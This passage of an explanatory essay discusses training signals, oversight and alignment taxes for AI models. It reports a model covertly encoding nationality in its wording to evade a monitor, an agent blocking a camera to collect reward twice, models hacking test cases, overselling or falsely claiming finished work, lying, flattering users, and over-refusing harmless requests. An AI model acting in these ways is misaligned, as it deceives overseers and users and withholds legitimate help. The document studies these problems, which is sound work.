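where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the actual consequences. The summary no longer gains anything from the client's rating, so the model has no incentive to slant it unless the slant itself wins approval. The overseer does not have to notice the slant for this to work.

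The researchers tested the method on simulated loan applications with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any hint of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary and MONA versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted toward the rewriting step.

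Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a post also titled *MONA* that ordinary training produced near-perfect decisions without alerting the monitor. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with the same finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the quality of its decisions fell sharply. The MONA version scored about 70%, the most it could achieve without using nationality.

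The experiment shows that a model can defeat a monitor whose verdict is part of the model's reward, but not that the penalty for mentioning nationality caused the model to hide it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still encoded the information covertly, so the reward for the final decision was enough to produce this behavior without a penalty. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

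MONA reduced measured performance by about 30 percentage points here, but all of those points had come from information the model was not supposed to use. In a programming experiment, the MONA version also earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back. Where the reward is accurate, a lower reward means worse actual performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and proved to be brilliant, but that an overseer would probably not have approved in advance.

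Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, doubts that the example is so damaging, because Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, took the move seriously as soon as he saw it. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, expects approval to allow performance well above the human level, because people can recognize good ideas they could not have produced. He finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one. He does not claim that MONA would match training on results when the reward is well specified.

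The loss also depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated it and led to the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier, the best version never used the trick but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain much of the shortfall.

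MONA differs from coarse oversight because the overseer has to judge how useful each step is, which is a fine-grained quality signal. The model can still learn to make a single step look better than it is, and a developer would need a separate check for egregious failures. MONA does exclude feedback from results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. A developer using MONA for merger advice would therefore have to keep client renewals and other deployment metrics out of the approval score, even though rivals could train on them.

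MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought did limited harm and could usually be detected and patched. When a reader asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked, one reply was that it often lowers the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still uncommon.

### Choosing simpler jobs

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by building only systems whose work people can judge. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* calls for broad agreement not to build an AI chief executive, a common example of a system that would need AI-assisted oversight. It also calls for a norm of doing less ambitious things properly. Its author finds AI-assisted oversight somewhat circular, because it relies on a safe assistant to show that the next system is safe, and nobody has yet shown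 how to build the first safe assistant. For mergers, the alternative might be a model that extracts debts and tests spreadsheets while bankers decide on the price.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that it is often sensible to restrict an agent to well-understood settings, such as games and highly structured tasks. But they point out that many developers intend their advanced agents for much more varied work.

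A commenter on *Quick thoughts* objects that the danger comes from how competent a system is, whatever job people give it, so a very capable model confined to simple tasks could still be dangerous. If developers keep making models smarter but train them only on feedback from the outside world, the commenter expects systems that can predict and manipulate whatever people observe. This puts two of the arguments for separation in conflict, because the more of a model's capability comes from pretraining, the less a simple job limits what it can do.

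The author replied that the training method also matters, and that without reinforcement learning or similar training, developers would probably not get goal-directed agents for a long time. Another commenter noted that someone could turn even a passive question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. The author did not disagree, but said that in that case "someone else" would get the agents.

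## The view that commercial pressure corrects bad signals

According to the third view, competition corrects bad training signals because a model trained on a flawed signal is a worse product. Its developer therefore has a commercial reason to find and fix the flaw, and on this view work on better oversight pays for itself. Suppose an AI model that forecasts how mergers will turn out is trained on scores that favor optimistic forecasts. The model learns to write optimistic forecasts, some clients overpay for businesses, and those clients take their next deal to a rival.

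According to both the market view and the pressure argument, developers will train on fine-grained quality signals, and neither position depends on developers holding back. They differ on whether a developer can keep using a bad signal for as long as its model sells, as the pressure argument holds, or will soon be outsold by a rival with a better signal, as the market view holds. The answer depends largely on whether customers can tell better work from work that only looks better, and how soon.

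### A race towards alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, agrees that AI companies are racing but argues that the race has produced better-aligned models. The pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build alignment tools.

Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other misbehavior. A separate judge model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number a team can improve step by step, though he said it was imperfect. Measured misalignment fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Google and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, with significant progress.

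Rinehart connects this record to Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*, which argues that people often learn only afterwards whether a precaution made them safer. Wildavsky therefore preferred building the capacity to absorb shocks to trying to predict and prevent every harm, because each correction makes the next one easier. A developer following this advice would release a model, find out what it had learned from its training signals, repair those signals and apply the lessons to the next model.

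The fall in Petri scores is good evidence that developers can reduce measured misbehavior while capabilities rise, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", yet xAI competes with the other companies, so something besides the market must help explain the difference. Rinehart also warns that the trend may not hold when models become ten times more capable.

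The audit score is itself a proxy, so a team that trains until the score improves may remove only the misbehavior its tests can find, as Cotra's imaginary company did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models, oversold their work much more often than the company's published assessments had led him to expect. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual use of the models on long and very difficult tasks, and part to Anthropic fitting its training too closely to its metrics and internal experience. One researcher's experience cannot overturn the trend, but it suggests that the scores improved faster than the behavior.

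### When alignment pays for itself

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a scale that runs from "no tax", where a system loses no performance by being aligned, to "max tax", where it loses all of it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) extends the scale below zero, to systems that are more capable because they are aligned. It gives the example of GPT-4, which is more useful and better aligned than the version that was only pretrained. If most alignment methods made systems more capable, a developer who neglected them would fall behind.

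AE Studio's *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025) applies the idea to RLHF, which researchers developed to make models less harmful and the leading companies adopted because they could not compete without it. The post compares this to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 as investment continued. Debate may be another example. *Alignment and capabilities* points out that the 2018 paper proposing it as a safety method also found that it made image classification more accurate.

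Commenters on the 2024 post raised several objections. One noted that RLHF raters reward answers for being both helpful and harmless, and doubted that dropping the harmlessness criterion would make a model less capable. The gain may therefore come from rewarding helpfulness, while rewarding harmlessness still imposes an alignment tax. Another pointed out that spending money on alignment still puts a company behind if it knows a cheaper way to improve its model. A third accepted that alignment research might make AI more useful on average, but argued that a safe version of a very powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

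The post's defenders replied that they meant only methods that improve safety and capability together so strongly that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt them. Some measured alignment taxes are indeed negative. But as Leike explains in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the pressure argument applies again whenever a method reduces performance.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that small alignment taxes may not matter, because the market for advanced AI will probably be very inefficient at first. A developer could then accept a slightly weaker product without losing many customers. This is a good reply to the pressure argument, but it also weakens the market view, because the same inefficiency could let a developer keep a slightly misleading signal.

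### Three reasons to want a good signal

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed about why a flawed signal matters. Their exchange followed a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had asked Shah to explain debate, the method in which copies of an AI argue before a judge. Shah wants developers to train on the judge's verdicts, which he hopes will provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack.

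Shlegeris answered that people have three separate reasons to want such a signal:

- **Misaligned generalization.** A bad signal may teach a model habits or goals that carry over to other situations. The most serious example is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Shlegeris agreed that bad signals raise this risk but did not think the effect would be overwhelming.
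- **Dangerous exploitation.** A model may exploit a flaw in the signal through actions that are catastrophic in themselves. Shlegeris doubted that this was very important. Earlier AIs would have exploited flawed signals too, and people would have noticed the bad but survivable results.
- **Lost usefulness.** A model that exploits its signal does less of what the developer trained it to do. Shlegeris considered this the most important reason to work on better oversight.

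Shah was much less sure about generalization and thought the effect could be large. He was less worried about exploitation, though "not unworried", and agreed that it would not surprise developers. He did not expect scheming to surprise them either, though he thought that was somewhat more likely. Shah also thought that making models more useful could benefit safety. If better training can make a small model as competent as a larger one, developers can use the small one, which he thinks is less likely to scheme. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah in December 2025, reports that Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely.

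They also disagreed about whether a better quality signal would improve the safety check. Shlegeris argued that it would not help train an AI monitor, because dangerous actions are so rare that developers have to create artificial examples, and they already know the right labels for those. Shah suggested training a general reasoner through debate and then simply asking it to monitor, since it might be less likely to rely on quirks of the artificial examples. In the merger case, a model that had learned to argue about the quality of analyses might also be better at noticing that an analysis leaves out a pension debt.

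Customers pay directly only for usefulness. Suppose a developer is training a model to write financial analyses, and replaces client ratings with rankings from bankers who have checked the accounts. The analyses become more useful, and training rewards the model less for deceiving its raters, so the change has both commercial and safety benefits. However, once the analyses are good enough to sell, the developer has no commercial reason to look for hidden goals in the model that do not affect them.

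Early harms help only if developers trace them to the training signal and repair it. According to Greenblatt, correction can also fail because companies choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. This favors methods that produce honest models, but also methods whose models exploit the signal during training and behave well afterwards. A scheming model could do this, so companies cannot reliably use customer experience to distinguish scheming models from honest ones.

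If better signals make better products, safety researchers may not need to develop them. Fabien Roger made this argument in a discussion collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, guessing that people working on capabilities would adopt debate if it improved average feedback. Shah answered that developers need practice with MONA, the method that replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval. A company that first tried it when problems appeared would do it badly, because nobody there would have learned to give good approval.

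### Four kinds of flaw

Market correction works best on flaws that customers see quickly. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, "loves hacking test cases", meaning it got its code past the tests without properly solving the problem. A programmer who uses the code soon finds out. Leike also mentions that o3, an OpenAI model, lied a lot. In the discussion of *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, one participant expected companies to correct such behavior very soon, because feedback against flagrant lying is as easy to get as feedback on a mathematics answer.

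Greenblatt's experience partly supports this view. Opus 4.5 regularly stopped before finishing large tasks and claimed to be done, while Opus 4.6 was significantly better. In April 2026, he gave a 70% chance that the problems he had described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. But he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

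A flaw is much harder to correct when customers see it late. Shah imagines a coding model that has learned to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. The errors appear once a program is in use, and the team blames the difficulty of anticipating everything. Roger restates the problem as developers patching failures one by one without noticing that the training method produces them.

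The delay is longer for merger advice. Suppose 50% of mergers fail when clients follow sound advice and 55% fail when they follow advice from a model trained on a flawed signal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would need results from about 1,600 mergers for each kind of advice. If the results take three years and the developer releases a new model every four months, it will have released nine newer models by the time the first results arrive, and clients will have chosen among them without this information.

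The market rewards flaws that customers like. A chief executive who has already decided to buy a company may prefer a merger model that supports the purchase. Such flattery raises both ratings and renewals, so measuring customer satisfaction more accurately only strengthens the bad signal. Greenblatt guesses that much of what people call AI psychosis, in which chatbots reinforce users' delusions, came from models such as GPT-4o going along with the user's mood. But OpenAI withdrew one overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, so even this kind of flaw can become a commercial problem once it is obvious enough.

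Other flaws don't hurt the customer because someone else bears the harm. A commenter on the negative-tax post gave the example of spambots. A developer could train one on people's ratings of how human its messages look and how much they make readers want to buy. Better ratings would make the spambot more useful to the spammer and more of a nuisance to everyone else. Similarly, a merger model might learn to write filings that hide a loss of competition from regulators. Its client would gain, and consumers would pay higher prices.

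A related problem is that customers do not pay for most safety research, though the public has a large stake in it. Greenblatt expects companies to fix sloppy work where it slows down their own AI development. They could do this by collecting better labels for tasks that are fairly easy to verify, but those labels might do little for difficult safety questions. He concludes that commercial incentives may help a lot but will not solve the problem.

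Defenders of the market view can reply that nobody wants to buy the most dangerous behavior. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* gives the extreme example of an AI that kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No customer needs a system that plans so far ahead, so developers lose almost nothing by preventing it from doing so. The lack of demand removes one reason to build such a system deliberately. But it gives developers little reason to look for dangerous long-term goals that training has produced by accident, as long as the product sells.

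### Reputation, liability and large buyers

The market can correct flaws that individual customers miss. A client who discovers a missing pension debt can warn others, so the developer may lose sales everywhere within days over a flaw that took one company years to find. Large companies can also test a model before they buy it, demand audits and write penalties into contracts. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* adds that people often willingly give up some capability for reliability.

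Large buyers will catch more of the flaws that take a long time to appear. A bank that advises on 200 mergers a year can compare far more cases than one client can, although it would still need eight years to collect 1,600 results for a single model. It could test the model on old mergers instead, but the model may have learned their outcomes during pretraining. Large buyers also help less when they like the flaw or when it harms other people instead of them.

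In those cases, liability can give the developer a reason to repair the flaw by making it pay for the harm. Suppose each of four flaws does $10 million of harm and costs $3 million to repair. The table shows how repairing each flaw would affect sales and what share of the harm the developer must expect to pay for the repair to break even.

| Flaw in the merger model | Change in sales after repair | Share of harm needed |
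|---|---|---|
| Clients see it quickly | +$6 million | None |
| Clients see it late | +$1 million | 20% |
| Clients like it | −$2 million | 50% |
| Others bear the cost | No change | 30% |

If injured parties can prove their case only one time in ten and recover the full harm when they do, the developer expects to pay 10% of the harm. In this example, that is too little to change the developer's decision on any of the three flaws that market pressure does not correct. Stronger disclosure rules or larger damages could raise the share above the threshold. But liability has no effect on harms that nobody traces to the model, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it and its insurers are worth.

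## What restraint costs

Whether a developer loses business by showing restraint depends first on how much worse its model becomes. If a merger model trained with restraint is almost as good as its rivals, the developer can keep most of its clients, but if it is much worse, few companies will choose restraint on their own. Researchers have measured alignment taxes in many experiments, but most of these measure the loss from adding safety training to a model, which differs from the loss from leaving out a quality signal.

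### From lost time to a tax

In 2017, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated how much time taking care would add to an AI project. His Alignment Forum essay *aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. If the careless project needed two years, the careful one would need at least three, and if the careless project needed ten, the careful one would need at least twelve.

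He argued mainly from other kinds of engineering. NASA, for example, has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. He expected some of the delay to come from oversight. A careful project might build a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first, and would have to wait for people to approve each major action. These comparisons make some delay plausible, but they don't establish how long it would be for AI. The careless project he imagined was also building an unlimited superintelligence, so his estimate is little help in predicting the delay for a company deciding how to train its next merger model.

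Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to LessWrong's summary, Christiano saw two ways to deal with it. Companies and governments can pay the tax by accepting a weaker or later system or by agreeing to share the cost. Researchers can reduce it by making easily aligned algorithms competitive or by finding ways to align algorithms that are already competitive. If the pressure argument is right, few companies will pay much of the tax voluntarily, so reducing it is the more promising approach.

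### Three taxes and a conversion into computing

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the cost into three parts:

- **Performance tax:** what the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one.
- **Development tax:** the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback.
- **Time-to-deployment tax:** the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

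Leike illustrates the last two with InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost does not depend on the size of the model, so it becomes a smaller share as models grow. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut this to about three by reusing code and data. Leike did not expect the saving to last, because models will need new training methods for work that people struggle to judge.

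The tax that matters most depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. If one AI system could suddenly improve itself far beyond all others, a rival that was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, delay matters much less, but small differences in cost and performance can decide who wins over that time. The market for merger models is closer to the gradual case, so even a small performance tax could eventually matter.

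Leike writes that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who build on a company's model can easily switch to a cheaper one. His one example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Two rivals with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. But he notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the example does not show that the safeguards caused OpenAI to lose customers.

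The 10% figure is more convincing for some products than for others. A company that answers a million customer questions a day with AI may spend much of its budget on computing, and a 10% increase could wipe out its profit. But if a bank pays $500 for the computing behind an analysis of a $500 million purchase, a 10% increase adds only $50. The bank would pay far more than that for better advice, so it will care about any loss of quality that extra computing cannot restore.

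To compare performance taxes, Leike converts them into computing. If an aligned model needs T% more computing in use to match the unaligned model on some task, the tax on that task is T%. One way to spend the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers and the system keeps the best. Best-of-2 on every task doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%. Leike puts best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, because 4 × 10% = 40%. This counts all four runs, although the unaligned model would also have needed one. Counting only the extra runs, as the best-of-2 figure does, gives

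tax = share of tasks × (n − 1) = 10% × 3 = 30%.

By this rule, a 10% tax pays for a second attempt at one task in ten.

However, best-of-n works only if the developer can identify the best answer. For code, tests can do this. Choosing between two acceptable merger analyses takes a fine-grained quality signal, the kind a restrained developer has declined to use in training. A coarse check can reject an analysis with fabricated figures, but if both analyses pass, the developer can only choose at random, and the second run hasn't improved the result. The developer could keep bankers' rankings out of training and still use them to choose among finished analyses. This would recover some of the lost quality without changing the model, though the choice would still favor any mistakes that most bankers share.

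A much larger tax may be acceptable where no customer is comparing products. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If the research needed for a new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11% of the budget.

### What safety training took from earlier models

A single number for the alignment tax can mislead, as InstructGPT shows. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* recounts OpenAI's finding that the first version did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining data into the later training removed most, but not all, of the loss. Yet on requests from OpenAI's own users, human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.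 The training had imposed a small tax on benchmark scores while making the model much more useful. The comparison leaves out any loss from content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, they trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, each response had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, the responses came from the SafeChain dataset and included long reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on difficult mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 new harmful requests.

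| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Both required very little development effort, since the training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

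Leike's method gives a rough size for these performance taxes, assuming that the model has the same chance of success on every question, that its attempts are independent and that a checker can always recognize a correct answer. After SafeChain training, the model would need a second attempt on about 29% of questions to regain its earlier accuracy, which is a tax of 29%. After training on short refusals, it would need about 2.6 attempts per question, a tax of roughly 160%. Both are well above the 10% that worried Leike.

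Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when a developer trains for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Their results vary too much to show how large it is. On a second reasoning model, made by DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the score on the science questions by only one percentage point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third, LIMO, it lowered the score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

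The origin of the training examples may explain some of this variation. SafeChain's responses came from a close relative of the DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples resembling a model's own writing do less damage. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that imitating whole responses from another source disturbs a model's general reasoning while providing little guidance at the few points that determine whether it complies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the tax appears under particular training and testing methods. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

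### Results with little measured loss

Several projects in 2026 reported much smaller taxes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the earliest stage of training, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. Some of the models were given extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%.

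The average score on seven capability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout training, and to 0.47 when they added them only near the end. These losses are about 4–8% of the starting score, though the researchers call them a minimal tax. The score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell further, from 0.66 to 0.55. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, which was too much computing for them to repeat the runs and see how much of the difference was chance.

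Other projects change how safety training adjusts the network. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute part of the tax to forgetting, because a change that makes a model safer can overwrite something it needs for other work. Their method removes the conflicting part of each change. In a network with two weights, where raising the second improves general skill, safety training might raise the first weight by 3 and lower the second by 1. The method would raise the first by 3 and leave the second alone. In real networks, which have billions of weights, it protects only the skills researchers choose to measure, and only approximately.

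*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar correction with joint training on safety and reasoning tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Smaller and larger models improved slightly on the same capability tests.

But after SAVeR² training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.67% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.67%. Judging by its matching safety scores, this is the same version that lost almost nothing on the capability tests. Extra training on harmless requests reduced refusals to 22.33% but lowered safety by about three points. The researchers chose requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, a bank would notice if the model it used for merger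 work refused to explain how a company can fight off a hostile takeover.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for better training methods. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small open models. The best method for each kind closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

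The winning methods caused no clear loss of capability because the researchers disqualified any method that did. A method failed if its score on any of three capability tests fell below the original model's by more than chance could readily explain, so a method that caused a small loss could still pass. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find methods that address these failures without a clear loss of capability, but not that safety training usually avoids such a loss.

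It also suggests that the development tax is falling. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the project paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure, not counting the processors that trained the models. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, which don't exist for failures that nobody has yet recognized.

### Adding safety and forgoing a signal

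A developer can add every one of these safety methods to a merger model and still train it on client ratings and bankers' rankings. A low tax on safety training therefore does not show that a developer can leave those signals out without making the model much worse. Measuring that loss requires training the same model with and without each signal. Suppose a developer makes four versions of its model, and bankers who have checked the accounts score each version's analyses out of 100.

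| | No safety training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on bankers' rankings | 80 | 78 |
| Not trained on bankers' rankings | 71 | 70 |

In this example, safety training lowers the score of the model with the rankings by two points, and most studies of the alignment tax would report that figure. When both models have had safety training, the one without the rankings scores eight points lower. The example could just as easily have had safety training lower the score substantially and the rankings add almost nothing.

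The bankers who score the final analyses must also be better informed than those whose rankings trained the model. If the same hurried bankers did both, the model trained to please them would score highest even if its advice had become worse. A complete test would also count the egregious failures in all four versions.

Restraint also saves money, so its development tax is negative. If a developer needed 50,000 rankings that each took an hour, and paid $150 an hour, leaving them out would save $7.5 million. The developer could spend that on a larger pretrained model or on more careful safety checks. A fair comparison would give the same total budget to the versions trained with and without the rankings.

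Outside researchers struggle to make even the simpler comparison, because companies seldom release the unaligned versions of their models. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead alters a finished model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, and uses the result as a stand-in for the unaligned version. This works because a single direction in the network largely controls refusal. The effects of training on bankers' rankings are probably spread much more widely through the network, so the reliable method is to train two copies from the same starting point.

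Some experiments already contain parts of this comparison. In the results from Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the model's score by 22.6 points, so a developer who skipped it would have fallen far behind. It also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, which supports the claim that capability training can change how safely a model behaves. But the model had learned by imitating worked solutions, and its harmful answers openly complied with bad requests, which a coarse check can catch.

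SAVeR² includes a version trained without the rewards for reasoning tasks. It scored 90.6 on a mathematics test, compared with 93.1 for the full version, and 30.1 on a programming test, compared with 33.7. Leaving out those rewards did not consistently improve safety. One safety score rose by less than a point, while a score for the safety of the model's reasoning fell from 78 to 62. However, most of these rewards came from answers that a program could check, and defenders of separation do not object to training on such rewards.

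The dispute is mainly about judgments of open-ended work, where the evidence is more mixed. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training on people's choices of the more helpful response. The model's helpfulness score rose from 61.6 to 65.4, but its average on five capability tests fell from 76.9 to 71.5, with the largest drops in following instructions and grade-school mathematics. A developer who skipped this training would have given up 3.8 points of helpfulness but avoided the 5.4-point drop in average capability.

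Training on a random selection of the same data produced 84% of the gain in helpfulness with 39% of the loss in capability. But the model had already been through its maker's post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of additional training on human preferences, not the effect of having none. A developer that used no human feedback would probably lose far more quality than one that skipped only this additional training, given that evaluators preferred InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times its size. InstructGPT learned from example answers as well as comparisons, though, and a developer can supply example answers without ranking anything.

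The rubric experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the merger case because it compared cruder and finer grading of open-ended answers, including some about finance. The finer rubrics improved the model's score on a separate finance benchmark by about 12%. The cruder rubrics already ranked acceptable answers, so a developer who used only a coarse check might give up a larger improvement.

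## What the market for expert judgments shows

Developers rarely publish tests of the same model trained with and without expert rankings, but the amount they spend on expert judgments is some guide to what they expect to gain. The suppliers include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists and pairs them with AI labs that need human judgment, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

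### What developers buy

Sacra's *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure* describes the most basic kind of order, in which a developer sends a batch of its model's outputs and workers rank them, write better ones or flag failures. A banker given a batch of merger analyses might rank three of them, rewrite the best one for the model to imitate, and reject a fourth because it invents a revenue figure. The developer pays the same banker for the ranking, which is a fine-grained quality signal, and for the rejection, which is coarse oversight.

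Developers also buy rubrics and simulated workplaces where an AI agent can practice. Mercor's experts write the tasks and the rubrics, and Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July 2026, builds copies of the software that the agent uses to do the tasks (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

### From a lawyer's draft to a reward

Suppose a developer wants its model to handle some of the legal work involved in buying a company. A data company finds a lawyer who has done this work for years and asks them to write a realistic task. The lawyer assembles 40 supplier contracts and asks for a memo on which suppliers must consent to a change of owner and what the buyer should do about them. The lawyer also writes a reference answer.

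The first draft of the rubric has three criteria: the memo finds the relevant clauses, explains the risk well and gives practical advice. A second lawyer scores some sample memos quite differently from the first because they disagree about what "well" and "practical" mean. They replace those words with specific points that a grader can look for. They also try the task on the developer's current model. If every memo earned full marks, training could not use the scores to improve the model, and the lawyers would have to make the task harder.

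During training, the model writes several memos for the same task, and an AI judge applies the rubric to each. The table shows four of these memos.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all three contracts that require consent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warns that the main supplier can leave at 30 days' notice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises getting consent before signing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
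| States its conclusion first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a clause that does not exist | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Reward (total ÷ 10)** | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Reward minus the average** | | +0.425 | +0.225 | −0.075 | −0.575 |

In a common training method, the developer subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.575, from each memo's reward and adjusts the model in proportion to the difference. This makes the model more likely to write memos like A and much less likely to write memos like D.

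The last criterion is a coarse check. A developer who used it alone would still discourage invented clauses but would lose the information in the other four criteria.

The rubric also leaves out anything both lawyers overlooked. If neither thought of bank loans that fall due when a company changes hands, a memo that doesn't mention those loans can still earn full marks.

One rubric can affect a lot of training. Suppose the two lawyers spend a total of six hours on it at $150 an hour, and the data company pays them two thirds of what it charges the developer. The developer then pays $1,350. If the rubric scores 10,000 memos, it costs 13.5 cents per memo, plus the cost of running the AI judge. Paying a lawyer to read each memo for half an hour would cost at least $75 per memo.

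### Simulated workplaces

Lazarus compares Deeptune's product to a flight simulator in which agents learn to use programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, likens it to experts working inside a video game. The agent can open files, use professional software and work through tasks with several steps, as an employee would.

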